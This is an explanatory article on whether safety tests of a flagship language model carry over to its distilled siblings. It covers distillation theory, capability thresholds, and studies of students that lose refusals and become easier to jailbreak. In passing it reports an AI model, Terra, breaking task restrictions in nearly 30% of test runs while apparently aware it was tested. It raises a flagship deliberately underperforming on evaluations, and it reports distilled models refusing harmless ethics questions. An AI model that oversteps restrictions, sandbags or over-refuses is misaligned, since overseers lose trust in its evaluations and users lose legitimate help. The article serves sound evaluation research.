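# Whether safety evaluations of a flagship AI model transfer to its distilled siblings

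## Model families, distillation and what a safety evaluation measures

Developers release large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Gemini, in families. A family has a flagship, its most capable model at the time of release, and one or more siblings, which are usually smaller and cheaper. Before a release, the developer runs safety evaluations, which test, for example, whether the model could help someone attack a computer network, whether it deceives its users, and whether people can persuade it to comply with requests it had refused. A developer that has spent months testing its flagship must then decide which results it can reuse for a cheaper sibling and which tests it must run again.

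Developers have a strong incentive to reuse safety results across a model family, because the tests can take a great deal of computing time. Before releasing the GPT-5.6 family in July 2026, OpenAI spent the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours (about eighty years) on one Nvidia A100 chip on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its refusals across many kinds of harmful request. OpenAI reports this figure in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the document that describes the models' tests and safeguards. For the same card, OpenAI replayed past conversations with the new flagship to forecast how often it would produce forbidden content in real use, but did not do this for the other models in the family.

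### The GPT-6 family as an example

OpenAI's GPT-6 family is an example of such a range. OpenAI released the flagship, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September 2026, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) called it the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna followed nineteen days later. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models, slashing API costs* (Franzen, 2026) describes how work is meant to be divided among the models and gives the siblings' prices per token (a word or a fragment of one). In October OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra at half the price of GPT-6.1 Sol, according to its *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra*. In November it released a new flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, and a new sibling, GPT-6.2 Sol, and described their intended uses in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (Willison, 2026) lists the prices of both Astra models.

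| Model | Release in 2026 | Intended work | Price per million tokens, input / output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | The most complex projects, hard scientific and mathematical problems | $10 / $50 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 22 September | Recurring complex work such as building features and reviewing code | $2 / $10 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Summaries, extraction, straightforward questions | $0.10 / $0.50 |
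| GPT-6.1 Terra | 26 October | Filling out forms, drafting proposals, operating other software | $1 / $5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | The hardest projects | $8 / $40 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 17 November | Everyday work | $2 / $10 |

Luna costs a hundredth as much as GPT-6 Astra, but price is only a rough guide to ability. On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional computer tasks, OpenAI found that Terra performed on par with GPT-6 Astra at a tenth of the price per token. Names are a worse guide, since Sol was the flagship of the GPT-5.6 family in July and a mid-priced sibling by September.

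### Teacher, student and the two forms of distillation

Some siblings are made partly by distillation, which means training one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs or output probabilities of another, usually larger model, the teacher. The teacher may be the flagship, a mid-sized model or a model that the developer never released. A developer can also train a small sibling from scratch on similar data and sell it under the family name. A model sold in the same family as the flagship was therefore not necessarily distilled from it.

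Distillation takes two main forms, and understanding the difference requires knowing how a language model works. Given some text, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. In ordinary pretraining, the long first stage of training on an enormous body of text, the target at each position is the token that did come next. If a document reads "the doctor prescribed" and the next word is "aspirin", training raises the probability of "aspirin" and lowers the probabilities of the other tokens.

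Probability matching replaces that target with the teacher's probabilities. Suppose the teacher gives "aspirin" 50%, "ibuprofen" 30% and "bicycles" almost nothing. From this one sentence the student learns that ibuprofen would have been a sensible continuation and bicycles an absurd one, which it could otherwise learn only from many separate documents. Training reduces a measure of the difference between the student's probabilities and the teacher's, summed over all positions in the text. The developer needs the teacher's numerical outputs, so companies mostly use this method with their own models or with models whose weights are public.

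The other form, fine-tuning on text that the teacher wrote, needs only that text. Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model. The developer gives the teacher a large set of prompts, collects the answers, usually discards the bad ones, and trains the student to predict the rest, token by token. Anyone who can buy access to a model can try this, with or without the owner's consent. OpenAI treats unauthorised distillation as a safety problem in its own right. *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, describes the company's defences against outsiders who use it to extract a model's capabilities. The outsiders' students are not siblings in the sense used here, but they are trained in the same way.

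The training data also differs. In probability matching, it is mostly ordinary pretraining text, such as web pages, books and code, paired with the teacher's predicted probabilities. Training on the teacher's answers instead exposes the student to the teacher's behavior, including which requests it fulfills, when it refuses and how it words warnings.

### Where distillation enters a model's training

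A model goes through pretraining, a second phase of training that includes safety training, and release, when the developer surrounds it with filters and monitors. Developers do safety work at every stage. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2025), which covers a small, cheap member of the Gemini family, lists dataset filtering, supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback (training that rewards answers which people or other models rate well), and safety filters in the product.

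Probability matching, in the form described here, is part of pretraining. The student learns much of the teacher's knowledge, but the developer still has to safety-train it separately. Whether any of the teacher's safety training carries over depends partly on which version of the teacher supplied the probabilities, because a version fresh from pretraining has no safety training to pass on. It also depends on the text, because a page about cooking, for example, contains little that a teacher would refuse.

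Fine-tuning on teacher text happens after pretraining, and by then the teacher is normally a finished model. Its answers reflect its safety training, so the student can learn its refusals along with its other behavior, including bad habits. The developer may or may not give the student more safety training afterward.

Neither form of distillation carries over the last step, because filters and monitors are separate software that the developer chooses for each model. A safety test on a finished flagship therefore measures the combined result of several stages. A distilled sibling shares some of those stages, and a sibling that is only in the same family may share fewer.

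### What the tests measure

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when pushed to do its best. OpenAI, for example, tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra could break into well-defended computer systems on their own. The models found vulnerabilities and pieces of working attacks, but could not carry out a complete attack.

A propensity evaluation tests what a model tends to do, such as deceiving, cheating or overstepping instructions. Wheatley (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Terra for faster, better-performing AI agents* that OpenAI gave GPT-6.1 Terra simulated tasks with restrictions on the permitted methods, and that in nearly 30% of runs Terra broke the restrictions to complete the task. Wheatley also noted signs that Terra understood it was being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and it weakens the result because a model that recognises a test may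 behave better than it would in real use.

Capability and propensity tests call for different conditions. Evaluators give a model as much time to reason as possible to find the most it can do, but look at the settings with the least reasoning time to find how badly it may behave. OpenAI took this approach in *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for an August update of those models. It ran capability tests at maximum effort, to find an upper bound, and safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings it deploys. A model's capability and propensity scores can therefore come from quite different reasoning settings.

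A safeguard evaluation tests how well refusals, filters and monitors prevent harmful use. The usual measure is the jailbreak success rate, the share of adversarial prompts that draw a harmful answer. OpenAI tends to report the reverse, the rate at which the model resists. In one of its tests of GPT-6 Astra, automated attackers converse with the model over several turns and adapt to its replies. They get *n* attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. If a model withstood each attempt with probability *p*, and the attempts were independent, it would withstand all of them with probability *pⁿ*. Over a hundred attempts, that is about 37% if *p* is 99% and about 13% if *p* is 98%. The formula is only an illustration, because real attackers learn from earlier attempts, so the attempts are not independent. But it shows why a sibling that looks almost as robust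 as its flagship on single prompts can be much easier to break over many attempts.

OpenAI ran these jailbreak tests on the model alone, without the classifiers (programs that screen for harmful content) that it adds in production. The results therefore cover only one layer of protection, the model itself. A developer that wants to apply them to a sibling has to check the other layers separately.

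Capability results matter most when they bear on a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the developer's own framework requires extra safeguards. OpenAI's framework has a High and a Critical level. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity when, roughly, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach that level. Google's framework has critical capability levels, each with a lower alert threshold that gives an earlier warning. A rule-out is a finding that a model does not reach a threshold. A rule-in is either a finding that it does or a decision to treat it as if it does, as a precaution. The GPT-5.6 family had both. OpenAI treated all three models as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and ruled out High for all three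 in AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research.

System cards (Google calls them model cards) collect these results, and their layout gives some indication of what a developer thinks it can carry over between models. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers both the flagship and its sibling. For GPT-6.1 Terra, OpenAI published an *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), with separate sections on Terra's resistance to jailbreaks and on its alignment, that is, whether it acts as its developer and users intend. Google reuses more material across models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite* (2026), a model card from March, refers readers to the card of a larger model, Gemini 3 Pro, for details of the architecture, training data, known limitations and risk mitigations.

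### Which developers disclose distillation

Google and Meta have disclosed distillation for some of their small models. Google described Gemini 1.5 Flash in 2024 as distilled from the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. In its technical report on the Gemini 2.5 series, it said it used distillation for the Flash models and anything smaller. Meta pretrained the smallest Llama 3.2 models using the output probabilities of two larger Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, but not those of the 405-billion-parameter flagship.

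Google's newer model cards are vaguer. Google DeepMind describes Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as "based on Gemini 3 Pro", and the *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (May 2026) describes that model as "based on the Gemini 3 Flash reasoning foundation". Either phrase could mean distillation, pruning (in which a developer cuts parts out of a larger network), or merely a shared design.

OpenAI discloses less. Its description of GPT-5.6's training covers data sources, filtering and reinforcement learning but doesn't mention distillation. *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* says that OpenAI trained both siblings "with similar methods as GPT‑6 Astra", which is equally consistent with distillation and independent training.

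This limits what anyone can infer from the published tests. If an OpenAI sibling is easier to jailbreak than its flagship, the cause may be its size, its data, shorter safety training, or something lost in distillation, and outsiders cannot tell which. Such a result is good evidence about siblings but hardly any evidence about distillation itself. Testing the effect of distillation requires experiments in which the researchers know which model was distilled from which.

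Developers do not always infer a model's safety from tests of the model it was based on. Google DeepMind names Gemini 3 Pro as the basis of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but for dangerous capabilities it relies on tests of a different model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the ground that Flash-Lite is less capable. That reasoning, if valid, applies to any weaker model, distilled or not. Lower capability does not establish content safety, and Google tested Flash-Lite itself for that.

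The developer therefore has to ask about reuse separately for each of the three kinds of test. The flagship's result can cap the sibling's abilities only when the flagship stays below a threshold. If the sibling is no better at the relevant skill, it stays below the threshold too. When the flagship crosses a threshold, the sibling may be on either side. OpenAI, for example, placed GPT-6.2 Astra at High for AI self-improvement and GPT-6.2 Sol below High, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). The assumption that the sibling is no better at the relevant skill also needs its own evidence, as Terra's score on Agents' Last Exam suggests.

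Knowing that a sibling is less capable than the flagship does not help predict its tendencies from the flagship's result, because a less capable model is not necessarily more honest or careful. OpenAI cautions that an absence of observed failures in Astra does not establish that Astra is reliable in other settings, and generalizing to another model is a bigger step than generalizing to another setting.

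Whether a flagship's safety evaluation gives grounds for trusting a sibling's safeguards depends on the refusals the developer trained into the sibling and the software it runs around that model. Either can differ within a family. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that monitor a model's internal activity as it writes and can stop an unsafe answer midway. OpenAI named Sol and Terra as the models that have these classifiers, but did not name Luna.

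## What distillation theory predicts about inherited behaviour

Distillation adjusts the student's parameters to lower a single number, the loss. A difference from the teacher that barely raises the loss can survive training, so whether a flagship's refusals reach a distilled sibling depends partly on how much their absence would cost. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, introduced the standard loss, which has two parts. In the notation of *KDExplainer* (2021), simplified and with a scaling factor from the original paper restored, it is

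L = α · CE(y, s) + (1 − α) · τ² · KL(t′ ‖ s′)

The first part, the cross-entropy CE, is the ordinary pretraining loss. It is low when the student's probabilities *s* favor the token *y* that did come next. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's:

KL(t ‖ s) = Σ tᵢ · ln(tᵢ / sᵢ)

The sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. The divergence is measured in nats and is zero when the two models agree exactly. The weight α sets the balance between the two parts.

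The marks on *t′* and *s′* mean that a temperature τ has flattened both sets of probabilities before the comparison. If the teacher gives "aspirin" 50% and "bicycles" 0.01%, the ratio is 5,000 to 1. A temperature of 2 reduces it to its square root, about 71 to 1, so the unlikely tokens count for more. The factor τ² keeps the two parts in balance when the developer changes the temperature. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) got their best language-model students at a temperature of 1. The examples below use that setting, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

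Training lowers the average of L over the contexts in the training data, where a context is one position in a text together with everything before it. The average therefore falls most when the student agrees with the teacher in common contexts.

### What a lost refusal costs

Suppose that a teacher refuses a certain class of harmful prompts 99% of the time and its student refuses them 1% of the time. If refusing and complying are the only two options, the divergence in such a context is

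0.99 · ln(0.99 / 0.01) + 0.01 · ln(0.01 / 0.99) ≈ 4.5 nats

This is a very large penalty for a single position. But if such prompts make up one in 10,000 training contexts, completely reversing the teacher's behavior adds only 0.00045 nats to the average loss. A student could have twenty-two such reversals and still have an average divergence of 0.01 nats.

An average of 0.01 nats would also be an unusually close match. Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Traps and Guards*, compared small and large models of the Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families as their developers had released them. The divergence ranged from about 0.12 nats per token on mathematics problems to 1.09 on open-ended requests. (They measured it in the reverse direction, averaging over the small model's own outputs, which makes no difference to the 4.5 nats in the example.)

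A student with enough capacity and training would learn the refusals in this example, because missing them incurs a large penalty in those rare contexts. The example therefore does not show that distillation loses refusals. But training always stops with some error left over, and a developer who watches only the average loss cannot tell whether that error consists of harmless differences in wording or missing refusals.

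If harmful prompts never appear in the training data, a student can reverse its teacher's behaviour on them without increasing its training loss. Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026) prove a similar result in *Adversarial Self-Distillation* for answers that begin by complying with a harmful request. If the training data contains no such openings, two models can have exactly the same loss even though one always goes on to refuse and the other never does. The proof assumes that a model's predictions in different contexts can vary independently. In a real network they can't, because the same parameters produce all of them, so what the student learns in one context affects its behaviour in others.

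Hinton and colleagues showed how far this generalization can go by distilling a network that recognizes handwritten digits into a smaller one, with every 3 removed from the student's training images. The student still classified about 87% of the 3s in the test set correctly. Most of its errors came from one parameter, the bias for the digit 3, which was too low. When they raised it, the student got 98.6% of the 3s right. The student had learned to recognize a 3 almost as well as if the gap in the data weren't there, using the teacher's probabilities on other digits, but it had not learned how often to answer "3". A digit classifier is very different from a chatbot, but the experiment suggests that abilities and tendencies can transfer differently. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) reports a similar split in language models, where broad properties of the teacher passed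 to students more readily than refusals tied to a rare trigger.

The direction of the KL divergence also affects what the student picks up. The formula above, known as forward KL, weights each token by the teacher's probability and so penalizes a student for leaving out tokens the teacher would produce. Reverse KL penalizes the student for producing tokens the teacher would not. In *ErrOPD* (2026), a teacher had the fault of writing a false identifier in place of a real one. After 42 training steps, forward-KL students departed from the real identifiers in 12.3% of samples, and reverse-KL students did so in none. A developer who knows only that a sibling was distilled therefore can't tell whether it is likely to share the flagship's occasional faults.

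### From one token to a whole answer

A safety test scores whole answers, whereas the distillation loss compares single tokens. Pinsker's inequality connects the two by limiting how much two models can differ in the probability they give to any event, such as "the answer contains working attack code". The difference is at most √(KL/2), which is about seven percentage points for a single token with a divergence of 0.01 nats.

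The divergence for a whole answer is the sum of the expected divergences at each token. Over 500 tokens, 0.01 nats per token adds up to 5 nats, and the bound becomes √2.5, or about 1.58. Two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so the bound stops being informative at 2 nats, which this student reaches after 200 tokens. A different bound, 1 − ½e^(−KL), always stays below 1, but at 5 nats it is 0.997, which rules out almost nothing. Zhan and colleagues measured between 96 and 905 nats per response for their pairs of siblings.

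These bounds give the worst case. Two models can diverge by hundreds of nats and still refuse the same requests, because many of their differences have nothing to do with safety. Zhan and colleagues found that much of the divergence came from common words such as "the" in places where neither model was likely to use them. The size of the divergence therefore doesn't show whether two models refuse similar requests, and the only way to find out is to test their refusals.

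*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) shows that small errors need not accumulate as an answer gets longer when a model is trained to predict the next token. Performance on the task depends on the model's overall generalization error, with no extra penalty for length. But this guarantee assumes that the student can represent the teacher exactly. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) dropped that assumption, noting that it may fail when a powerful teacher is distilled into a weaker student. They construct cases in which a good student exists but next-token training produces one whose error, relative to the best available student, grows in proportion to the length of the output. They also prove that no objective that sums losses token by token can avoid this in general. Their results plausibly apply to a small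 model distilled from a large flagship.

### Why students differ from their teachers

Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, measured how closely students match their teachers, mainly in image classifiers. They distinguished a student's accuracy from its fidelity, which they measured chiefly as the share of test images on which student and teacher choose the same label. When they distilled a group of five networks into one, the best training recipe reached 86% agreement. In another experiment, a student with the same design as its teacher agreed with it on only about 77% of test images. Students of a different teacher often matched the original teacher nearly as well as its own students did, which suggests that much of the agreement came from both networks labelling the same images correctly.

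Stanton and colleagues traced the mismatch between identically built networks mainly to optimization, the search for good parameter values. The student had enough capacity to match the teacher perfectly, but optimization settled on a poor solution. Training for 5,000 passes through the data raised agreement on the training images to only 83%. When the student started from a mixture with 37.5% of the teacher's final weights, agreement reached nearly 100%. A sibling made by pruning the flagship also starts from the flagship's weights, so it may end up closer to the flagship than one trained from scratch.

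The percentages describe small image networks and cannot be applied to GPT-6 or Gemini. But high accuracy does not seem to imply high fidelity to the teacher in language models either. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak and statistically insignificant correlation between how well students performed and how closely they agreed with their teachers. A sibling's good benchmark scores are therefore poor evidence that it has copied the flagship's behavior.

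Limited capacity adds to the problem for a student much smaller than its teacher. Busbridge and colleagues trained students and teachers of between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters. They fitted a formula that predicts a student's cross-entropy on ordinary text to within about 1% from the student's size, the amount of distillation text and the teacher's own cross-entropy. They observed the capacity gap, in which improving the teacher eventually makes the student worse. The KL divergence between student and teacher grew with the teacher's ability in every case. In students of 198 million parameters, the mismatch was greatest where the teacher was most confident. A well-trained refusal is a confident prediction, so it might be hard for a small student to copy, but the study used web text and did not test refusals.

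Because of the capacity gap, the flagship may also be the wrong teacher for a small sibling. *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) proposes that the student's size determines the best size for the teacher. When a developer picks smaller teachers, as Meta did for its smallest Llama 3.2 models, the flagship's propensity results describe a model that was not used in the sibling's distillation.

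Two further causes of divergence lie outside the matching process. The first is using a version of the teacher from before its safety training. A student could match that version exactly and still never refuse anything. The second is a flawed teacher. *Reliability-Safety Trade-off in AI Distillation* (2026) uses a mathematical model borrowed from statistical physics to predict that if a teacher is bad at telling hazardous requests from harmless ones, this limits how safe and reliable its student can be.

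The student's later training is the other cause. *Imprinting* (2026) studied students that had to choose between human welfare and an operational goal. Supervised safety fine-tuning after distillation made the students less inclined to avoid harm, whereas preference optimization, which trains a model to favor better answers over worse ones, made them more inclined to. A developer that safety-trains a sibling separately from the flagship can therefore make it more or less inclined to avoid harm, even if distillation had copied the flagship perfectly.

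### The ceiling argument

None of this undermines the main argument for reusing a flagship's capability results, because that argument does not require the sibling to resemble the flagship. It requires only that the sibling be weaker. In its strongest form it has two premises:

1. In every domain relevant to the threshold, the most the sibling can do is no more than the most the flagship can do.
2. The evaluators fully elicited the flagship's abilities, meaning that they found the most it can do with good tools, enough reasoning time and enough attempts, and the result was below the threshold.

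The sibling is therefore below the threshold too. This reasoning is valid whether the developer distilled the sibling or trained it from scratch. Poor distillation helps, since a student that failed to learn the teacher's dangerous skills is further below the ceiling. Google and OpenAI have relied on versions of this argument.

Distillation theory gives some support to the first premise, that the sibling is weaker than the flagship. In the experiments by Busbridge and colleagues, a student achieved a lower cross-entropy than its teacher only when the student was larger and the distillation text was limited. With more text, the student's cross-entropy rose back toward the teacher's. As Stanton and colleagues point out, a student that beats its teacher cannot have imitated it exactly, so closer imitation leaves less room for surprises. These results don't support the premise for a sibling that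 merely shares the flagship's brand name, and the developer has to show by other means that such a sibling is weaker.

Even for a distilled sibling, the support is incomplete, because cross-entropy is an average over all kinds of text and the premise concerns particular skills. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) lists distilled students that score above their teachers on some benchmarks and below them on others. Further training on computer code, for example, could make a small sibling better than the flagship at coding. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) argues that cross-entropy can be a poor predictor of how a model performs on a task. When users can draw many answers and keep the best, performance depends on how much probability the model gives to good answers.

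A ranking based on single attempts can also reverse when each model gets many attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* per attempt, it solves it at least once in *K* independent attempts with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. For example, a flagship might always solve half of the tasks in a test and never solve the others, while its sibling solves every task 10% of the time. With one attempt per task, the flagship leads by 50% to 10%. With fifty, the flagship still scores 50%, but the sibling scores more than 99%.

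Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling*, observed such reversals when they compared students before and after distillation. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, distillation raised one student's success on a single attempt by 7.8 percentage points but lowered its success over 1,024 attempts by 16.7 points. They also show that this can happen even when the teacher is better than the student on every problem. To establish the first premise, a developer should therefore compare the models over many attempts and task by task.

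The second premise is hard to establish because a test result shows what the evaluators got the model to do, which may be less than it can do. If they used weak tools or stopped early, or if the flagship recognized the test and deliberately underperformed, its true ability may be above the threshold. The flagship's score is then not an upper limit for the sibling, because a user with better tools could get more out of the weaker sibling than the evaluators got out of the flagship.

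A rule-in for the flagship does not carry down to a weaker sibling, which may be on either side of the threshold. The developer can test the sibling or treat it as dangerous as a precaution, which costs money and makes the sibling less useful but errs on the safe side. A rule-in does carry up, because the flagship must have reached any threshold that a weaker sibling reaches. If a developer rules the flagship out and then finds that a weaker sibling reaches the threshold, one of the two premises was false.

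A sibling's propensities may be stronger or weaker than the flagship's, so a low rate of deception in the flagship sets no upper limit on the sibling's rate. The weaker model may deceive less because it lacks the skill, or cheat more because it can't finish the task honestly. *Imprinting* provides evidence that propensities can vary separately from abilities. Its students learned from teachers that gave correct answers to the same knowledge and reasoning questions, and the training could pass on ability while making the students' later choices more or less safe, depending on the teacher.

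### Equal budgets

The ceiling argument concerns what models can do, but developers set capability thresholds because of the harm people could cause with the models, which depends partly on price. Suppose the flagship succeeds at a dangerous task in 10% of attempts, and a sibling succeeds in 5% but costs a tenth as much, which is the ratio between the token prices of GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Astra. For the price of one attempt with the flagship, an attacker can make ten with the sibling. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, four times the flagship's chance. At this price ratio, a sibling that succeeded in about 1% of attempts would match the flagship. Busbridge and colleagues warn more generally that small, powerful models reduce the resources that bad actors need.

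*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) showed that the effect can be large in practice. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software problems, an inexpensive model solved 15.9% with one attempt per problem and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt result by any model at the time was 43%.

The calculation assumes that every attempt has the same independent chance of success. If Brown and colleagues' model had had a 15.9% chance on each problem, it would have solved nearly all of them in 250 attempts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains why it solved fewer. Repeated attempts quickly raise the chance of solving any one problem, but a test contains many problems where that chance is close to zero, and these lower the average. If the sibling's overall success rate is 5%, it might have a 5% chance on every task, and ten attempts would then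 help a great deal. But it might instead always solve one task in twenty and never the rest, so that more attempts would not help.

The attacker must also be able to recognize a success. Brown and colleagues found that where no program could check the answers, the usual methods of choosing among them stopped improving after a few hundred samples. Someone trying to break into a computer can see whether the attack worked, but someone with ten different laboratory protocols and no expertise can't easily tell which is right, and may have to pay for an experiment to test each one.

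Cheap attempts do not refute the ceiling argument, because the flagship in the example would succeed about 65% of the time if it also had ten attempts, well above the sibling's 40%. But they make the second premise harder to satisfy. The flagship's result covers a sibling at a tenth of the price only if evaluators give the flagship at least as many attempts as an attacker could afford with the sibling. GPT-6 Luna costs a hundredth as much per token as GPT-6 Astra, so evaluators would have to give Astra a hundred attempts for every one that an attacker could buy with Astra.

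## Experiments that distil a model and then test the student

Researchers cannot tell from theory alone how much of a teacher's safety training transfers to its student, because a student with a low average loss may still lack some of the teacher's refusals or copy its faults. They can find out for particular models by distilling one themselves and testing the student.

In most of these experiments, the student was a small chat model that its developer had already trained to refuse harmful requests. Researchers can compare the finished student with its teacher to see whether the teacher's test results also hold for the student, and with its own earlier version to see whether distillation made it safer or less safe.

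### Copying a teacher's refusals

Safety training should be most likely to carry over when the student is trained on the teacher's own answers to harmful prompts. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini as the teacher. They gave it about 28,000 jailbreak prompts in ten languages and fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B on its answers (the last part of each name gives the number of parameters in billions). They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the student's weights and trains a small number of added ones, here about 0.5% of the total. They then tested the students on 3,150 other prompts and used GPT-4o to judge which answers were unsafe.

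The teacher's jailbreak success rate on this test was 3.1%. The students' rates were as follows.

| Student | Before distillation | After training on all the teacher's answers | After training on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

All three students got worse when they trained on the full set of answers. Llama's increase could be chance, but the other two students' increases recurred in repeated runs. Gemma ended with a rate seven times its teacher's after training only on that teacher's answers. Three larger students, with 12 to 14 billion parameters, also got worse, by between 0.9 and 8.4 percentage points.

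Much of the damage seems to have come from borderline refusals. Another model judged that about a third of o1-mini's answers stayed safe while engaging with the request, for example by discussing a controversial episode of history or steering through a risky role-play. A student that imitates the wording of these answers may learn to engage without learning how a capable teacher decides where to stop. When Zhang and colleagues kept only the simple refusals, Llama and Qwen became safer than they were originally, although Gemma's rate was still more than double its original one. Removing the other examples also shrank the data set, so some of the improvement may come from less training rather than better examples.

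Every student's score in school mathematics also fell by about five to eight points, and removing the borderline answers barely helped. The fine-tuning was evidently overwriting abilities the students already had, and it may have overwritten some of their original refusals too.

### Losing refusals while learning something else

A developer may also distil a sibling to improve it at ordinary tasks, using data with no harmful prompts. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) tested this on pairs of models from the same developer, like a flagship and its sibling. The teachers had 7 to 9 billion parameters and the students 2 to 3 billion. The students trained on about 15,000 harmless instructions, with a loss that gave equal weight to the reference answer and the teacher's probabilities.

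All three students became easier to jailbreak. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the jailbreak success rate rose from 12% to 40% for Llama, from 12% to 20% for Gemma and from 18% to 31% for Qwen. On another set, SORRY-Bench, Gemma's rate rose from 16% to 51%.

These figures come from training with a chat template, the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. When the students were trained on the same examples as plain text, Gemma's rate on SORRY-Bench rose only to 19% and Qwen's on HarmBench hardly changed, but Llama still reached 30%. All the tests used the chat template, as a real product would. The students trained on plain text may therefore have kept more of their refusals because the training barely changed their behaviour in the chat format. The teacher was the same in both cases, so nobody could have predicted from tests of the teacher which student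 would lose its refusals.

Budathoki and colleagues mainly blame the student's chat template, but their figures suggest that the teacher's template matters too. Gemma's rate on SORRY-Bench was 18% when only the student used the template and 51% when the teacher also used it. Distillation is not the only cause, since fine-tuning on the same chat-formatted data without a teacher took Gemma to 53%. For Llama, however, the teacher seems to have made matters worse, as the rate on HarmBench was 23% with fine-tuning alone and 40% with distillation.

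Refusals are only one part of a model's safety, and distillation affects the parts differently. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of making a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers: fine-tuning on worked reasoning, reinforcement learning, and distillation from a stronger reasoning model. It also compares the resulting models with ordinary instruction-tuned models.

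The distilled models were better at protecting privacy. The researchers placed personal details such as addresses and card numbers in the prompt and then asked for them. When shown three examples that encouraged disclosure, the distilled models leaked the details in 50% of cases, compared with 97% for the ordinary models. When shown three examples of refusal, they leaked them in 5% of cases, compared with 22% for the ordinary models.

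The distilled models did worse on other tests. The share of stereotyped answers to neutral prompts rose from 5% to 11%, and refusals of harmless questions about ethics rose from under 1% to 32%. On a set of adversarial prompts, the safety score fell from 80% to 20%. The same kind of model could therefore be too cautious with harmless questions and too compliant with harmful ones, and a single overall safety score would hide both changes.

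Kini and colleagues compared the distilled models with instruction-tuned ones, not with their teachers, so the figures don't show which changes the students copied. The models and data also differed across the three routes. The results support testing each kind of behaviour separately more than they support any claim that distillation is safer or less safe than the alternatives.

### The student's own base model

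One possible remedy is to teach the student the reasons for a refusal as well as the refusal. In deliberative alignment, a strong reasoning model receives a harmful prompt and the relevant safety policy, then writes out its reasoning and an answer. The developer removes the policy from the prompts, filters out bad answers and fine-tunes the student on the rest, so the student learns to apply the policy without seeing it. Reinforcement learning often follows.

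Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, tested seven teacher models with six student models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The larger teachers gave fewer harmful answers to the training prompts, but their students were not correspondingly safer. The safety gap between teacher and student did not track the teacher's size or ability, and it persisted after reinforcement learning. This evidence suggests that choosing a safer flagship as the teacher does not reliably produce a safer sibling.

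The unsafe answers seem to have come from the students' own behavior before distillation taught them to reason about safety. Pathmanathan and Huang measured the KL divergence between each student and its version from before the safety distillation, and found that the divergence was lower on unsafe answers than on safe ones.

They used this finding to make the students safer. They sampled eight answers to each prompt and kept the one for which the student's internal state least resembled that of its earlier version. This cut attack success by 28% to 35% on average across three benchmarks, but also somewhat reduced the students' general ability. It worked because many prompts that produced an unsafe answer on one attempt produced safe answers on most of the others. An attacker can exploit the same inconsistency by retrying until an unsafe answer appears.

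What a commercial sibling learned before its safety training corresponds to the earlier version. Two siblings that learned refusals from the same flagship could still fail on different prompts if they started from different base models.

### When an aligned teacher restores refusals

Distillation can also restore refusals very effectively. In *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety*, Guo, Ma and colleagues (2026) first damaged three chat models by fine-tuning them on a useful skill, such as writing database queries, mixed with 1,500 harmful examples. The damaged models gave harmful answers to 60–65% of 700 test prompts. The researchers then trained each one to match two teachers: the original model on harmful prompts, and the damaged model on the useful task so that the student would keep its new skill.

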